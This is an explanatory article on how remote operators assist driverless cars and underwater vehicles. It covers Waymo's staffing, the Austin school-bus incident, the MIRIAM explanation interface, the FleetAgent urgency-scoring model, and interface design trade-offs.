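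Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio doesn't measure workload, because some vehicles are off the road and agents don't each look after a fixed group. Waymo treats its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. All seven companies refused to disclose how often operators step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey then asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

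Waymo's staffing figure dates from February. By November, the service had grown from 400,000 trips a week to more than half a million, and a recall during the year covered 3,871 vehicles, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

### The cost of switching between cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents respond to requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. An agent usually spends only seconds on a request, then returns to a pool and gets one from another car. Agents therefore face an unfamiliar scene with nearly every request.

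Suppose a car has stopped behind a van. To regain situation awareness, the operator has to see the van and the oncoming lane, realise that the van is parked rather than queuing, and predict that the car will cross the centre line if it gets permission. A passenger might have watched the van's driver walk away, but the operator has only the current view unless the display includes what happened earlier.

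Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, call this effort the context-switch cost. They built an assistant to reduce it but did not measure the cost itself.

A few extra seconds per request can matter when many cars need help. Suppose ten operators each take 12 seconds per request. Together they can handle 50 requests a minute, so they keep up when 45 come in. If working out each scene takes 3 seconds longer, they can handle only 40 a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to join the queue will wait two and a half minutes. An explanation that takes 3 seconds to read and saves no time elsewhere would cause the same delay.

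In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and caused a backlog of requests to Waymo's remote agents. Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, and that a spike in requests delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. When thousands of cars might send the same request at once, it is better to make the request unnecessary than to improve its wording.

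### A question that got the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. These preliminary findings come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The agency had not yet determined the cause.

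The prompt has three weaknesses that an explanation could address. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. It also doesn't tell the agent why the car stopped or that the car will drive on after a "No". A fuller version might be, "Stopped for a possible school bus. Are its lights flashing or its stop arms out? If you answer no, the car will pass it."

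Better wording might not have prevented the mistake. The agent may have misread the video or seen some of the four other vehicles that passed the bus before the agent replied. But knowing the consequence of each answer at least tells an agent which one needs more care.

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites this incident as a reason for doubt. The software can reject a suggested path if it detects something in the way, but rejecting an answer about something it was unsure of is much harder. In this incident, the car had correctly stopped, and the agent's answer removed its reason to stay stopped.

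After a Waymo car hit a child, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. An agent in that position needs the location and a plain account of what happened before an explanation of why the software acted as it did.

### Asking an underwater vehicle why

Operators of underwater vehicles have a similar problem but usually have more time. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, an early chat interface from Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte, which makes software for these vehicles. The operator can type questions beside a map that shows the vehicle's predicted path.

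To build the explanation software, the researchers had an expert watch videos of missions and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. They turned this commentary into a decision tree that links each behaviour to its possible reasons. When an operator asks why the vehicle is doing something, the software checks the tree against the mission's status and history, gives each possible reason a probability, and puts the reasons into a template. It labels a reason "high confidence" above 80%, "medium" from 40% to 80% and "low" below 40%.

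In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, both with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. The operator can also ask why something is not happening. In another example, MIRIAM replies that the vehicle isn't getting a GPS fix because the mission doesn't allow one on that leg.

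The method works with any control software, including neural networks, because it doesn't rely on the software's internal workings. This is also its weakness, because the explanations contain an observer's interpretation, as did the dashcam commentaries used to train early driving models. Operators should find the explanations plausible because the expert is an operator too, but if the expert misunderstood a behaviour, everyone who uses the chat will misunderstand it too.

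The researchers also had to decide how much to tell the operator. A complete answer lists every possible reason, including doubtful ones, while a sound answer lists only those held with very high confidence. When the vehicle began to spiral, the complete answer had two reasons and the sound one would have had none. The complete answer is more useful in this case because both reasons are harmless, so the operator knows there is no need to intervene, even without knowing which is right. If one of the reasons were a leak, the vehicle could be lost if the answer left it out as unlikely. But with a dozen possible reasons, an operator might miss the one that matters.

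Chiyah Garcia and colleagues planned to test this trade-off with users. Informal feedback had suggested that phrases such as "it is likely" might lower operators' confidence in the system, which could make such phrases unsuitable for high-risk work.

*A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that gives language models a larger role. The models judge whether a vehicle can carry out a mission, plan it and run it in simulation, while the operator can approve or edit each action. They have access to a store of facts about vehicles and missions. Part of one test mission required a robotic arm, which the vehicle lacked. With a list of what each mission requires, the best model recognised in all five runs that the vehicle could do only part of the job. Without the list, it recognised this in two of five, and the models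 sometimes concluded that the vehicle could do everything. To catch that error, an operator would need to see which equipment each step depends on, which a fluent summary of the plan could easily leave out.

### FleetAgent: a summary and a score for every car

FleetAgent, from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, is meant to tell operators which cars need attention and why. Each car sends a message of about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for its camera images. The message contains:

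- the nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings
- the position, heading and predicted path of each object the car has detected
- the car's own planned path

A computer in the cloud converts each line or path into a form a language model can process, and keeps the ones most relevant to the car's plan. The model, based on Qwen2.5-VL, then describes the scene, explains the plan, evaluates it and scores its urgency from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate safety problem.

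To train and test the model, the researchers built a dataset called VecEval from recordings of human driving. They created faulty plans by replacing the driver's path with one from a different category, such as accelerating instead of holding a steady speed. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the explanations and scores, and people corrected them. The dataset has 12,754 training samples and 1,982 test samples.

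The table compares FleetAgent with general models. An urgency score counts as an error if it is below the human-checked score or more than 2 points above it. An automatic grader rated the texts, and higher ratings are better.

| Model | Input | Urgency errors | Text score | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | 40 kB message | 12.1% | 0.36 | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | The same data written out as text | 15.1% | 0.31 | 8.6 s |
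| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Camera images | 15.9% | 0.33 | 12.6 s |
| GPT-4o | The same data written out as text | 13.6% | 0.24 | 7.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same data written out as text | 16.0% | 0.45 | Not reported |

FleetAgent made a fifth fewer urgency errors than its main baseline, Qwen with text, and responded in about half the time. But the researchers trained FleetAgent, and not the other models, on this dataset, and they caution that this isn't a controlled comparison. Gemini also has an advantage in the text score because it drafted the reference texts.

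The error rates are also less impressive than they look, because 1,693 of the 1,982 test samples show ordinary human driving and only 289 have a faulty plan. If the correct scores were 0 to 2 for all the human plans and above 2 for all the faulty ones, a program that gave every car a 2 would have an error rate of 14.6%. The program's actual error rate would depend on how the scores were distributed, but FleetAgent's 12.1% may not be far below it. A control room would need to know how many of the urgent cases got a low score, which a combined error rate does not show.

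FleetAgent's 4.4-second delay is too long to prevent an imminent collision, but companies leave collision avoidance to the software in the car. The delay is acceptable for ranking cars that have already stopped.

More seriously, the message is limited to what the car has detected. If the car misses a pedestrian, the summary will omit the pedestrian and the score will be too low. The message format also has no place for a school bus's flashing lights. Because FleetAgent is separate from the planning software, its explanation is a judgement of the plan and may not give the reason the car chose it.

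No operators have tested FleetAgent. The researchers had no access to a working control room, so they used recorded data and left studies with people for later.

### Three alerts at once

An invented example shows what each kind of help could contribute. An operator gets three alerts within a second of each other, in this order:

| Car | One-line reason | Correct urgency |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Parked. A rear door may be open." | 1 |
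| B | "Stopped behind a parked van. Plans to cross the centre line." | 5 |
| C | "Stopped at a fire hose. Ambulance waiting behind." | 10 |

With only video, the operator needs 20 seconds to understand each scene and 10 seconds to respond. A one-line reason cuts the time to understand a scene to 10 seconds. The next table shows how long the ambulance waits for car C to get its instructions.

| What the operator has | Order of response | Ambulance's wait |
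|---|---|---|
| Video only | A, B, C | 90 seconds |
| Video and reasons, in order of arrival | A, B, C | 60 seconds |
| The same, but the operator reads all three reasons first | C, then the others | 26 seconds |
| Video, reasons and a ranked queue | C, B, A | 20 seconds |
| The same, but car C wrongly scores 0 | B, A, C | 60 seconds |

With three alerts, the reasons alone provide most of the benefit, since the operator can read them in about 6 seconds and then choose. Ranking becomes important in a long queue. With 30 alerts, reading every reason would take a minute, and a car at the bottom of the list would wait almost ten minutes for its turn.

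A follow-up question is most useful for car B. Before letting it cross the centre line, the operator might ask how long the van has been there, which the live video can't show. If the answer is "four minutes, with its hazard lights on", the van is unlikely to be waiting in traffic. The question adds perhaps 10 seconds, which is harmless if car C has already moved and only car A is waiting.

The wrong score for car C is dangerous because the sentence may be wrong too. Both depend on the same data, so if the car's software failed to identify the ambulance, both would leave it out. The operator would then see a low score and an unalarming sentence that seem to confirm each other. A small image from the rear camera would be a better check because it doesn't depend on the software recognising anything.

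A score can also be too low even when the car detects everything. If the scale covers only the car's own plan, a stationary car might get a 5 for being safe but inefficient. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects cases in which stopping was the problem. In Austin, a driverless car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting. In San Francisco, about ten robotaxis stopped together in narrow streets and blocked traffic.

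Scoring each car separately also fails to account for cars that block others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were doing this during the San Francisco power cut, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first. If car B were blocking five others, it should move up the queue even though its own situation had not changed.

Scores that are too high do less harm at first. If car A wrongly got a 10 and went first, the ambulance would wait an extra 20 seconds. But if high scores are often false alarms, operators may stop trusting the ranking. A control room could reduce the harm from both kinds of error by moving cars up the queue as they wait and by showing operators the reasons for the next few cars.

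### When chat is too slow

Typing a ten-word question takes about 15 seconds at an ordinary speed. If the answer takes 4.4 seconds to generate and 5 to read, the exchange lasts about 24 seconds, longer than the operator in the example spends on a whole alert. Speaking the question would save about 10 seconds, but that is still slow for work that Waymo's agents usually finish in seconds. The operator in MIRIAM's example had 15 minutes before the vehicle completed its objective, enough time for several questions.

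A picture is better than text for showing where things are. An operator who reads "Crossing the centre line to pass the van" has to imagine the path, but a line drawn on the video shows how close the car will come to the van and to oncoming traffic. Zoox's operators can see what the car detects and what it intends to do. FleetAgent's 40 kB message already contains enough to draw such a diagram without waiting for a language model, and the diagram might help operators more than the model's paragraph does. Peng and colleagues did not compare the two.

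A fixed phrase is better for common situations. Operators learn to recognise it at a glance, and the company can test its wording in advance and be sure that no language model will invent details. The school-bus prompt shows that even a short phrase needs testing. Fixed phrases can't cover every situation, though, and if other companies' requests have changed as Motional's have, a growing share of them may be about situations that nobody wrote a phrase for.

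Sentences are most useful for what a camera can't show, such as how long a van has been parked, which object the software is unsure about, or what the car will do after each answer. For a stopped road vehicle, a reasonable design would show the planned path on live video, a short reason, and the consequence of each answer next to its button. Chat would be available when the operator has time. Text would have a larger role underwater, where there may be little to see and the data link is weak.

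This design is an inference from how the work is done. The papers on MIRIAM and FleetAgent leave user studies to future work, so neither shows that explanations make remote operators faster or more accurate. Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and the time they take, but its letter to Markey included no figures for either.
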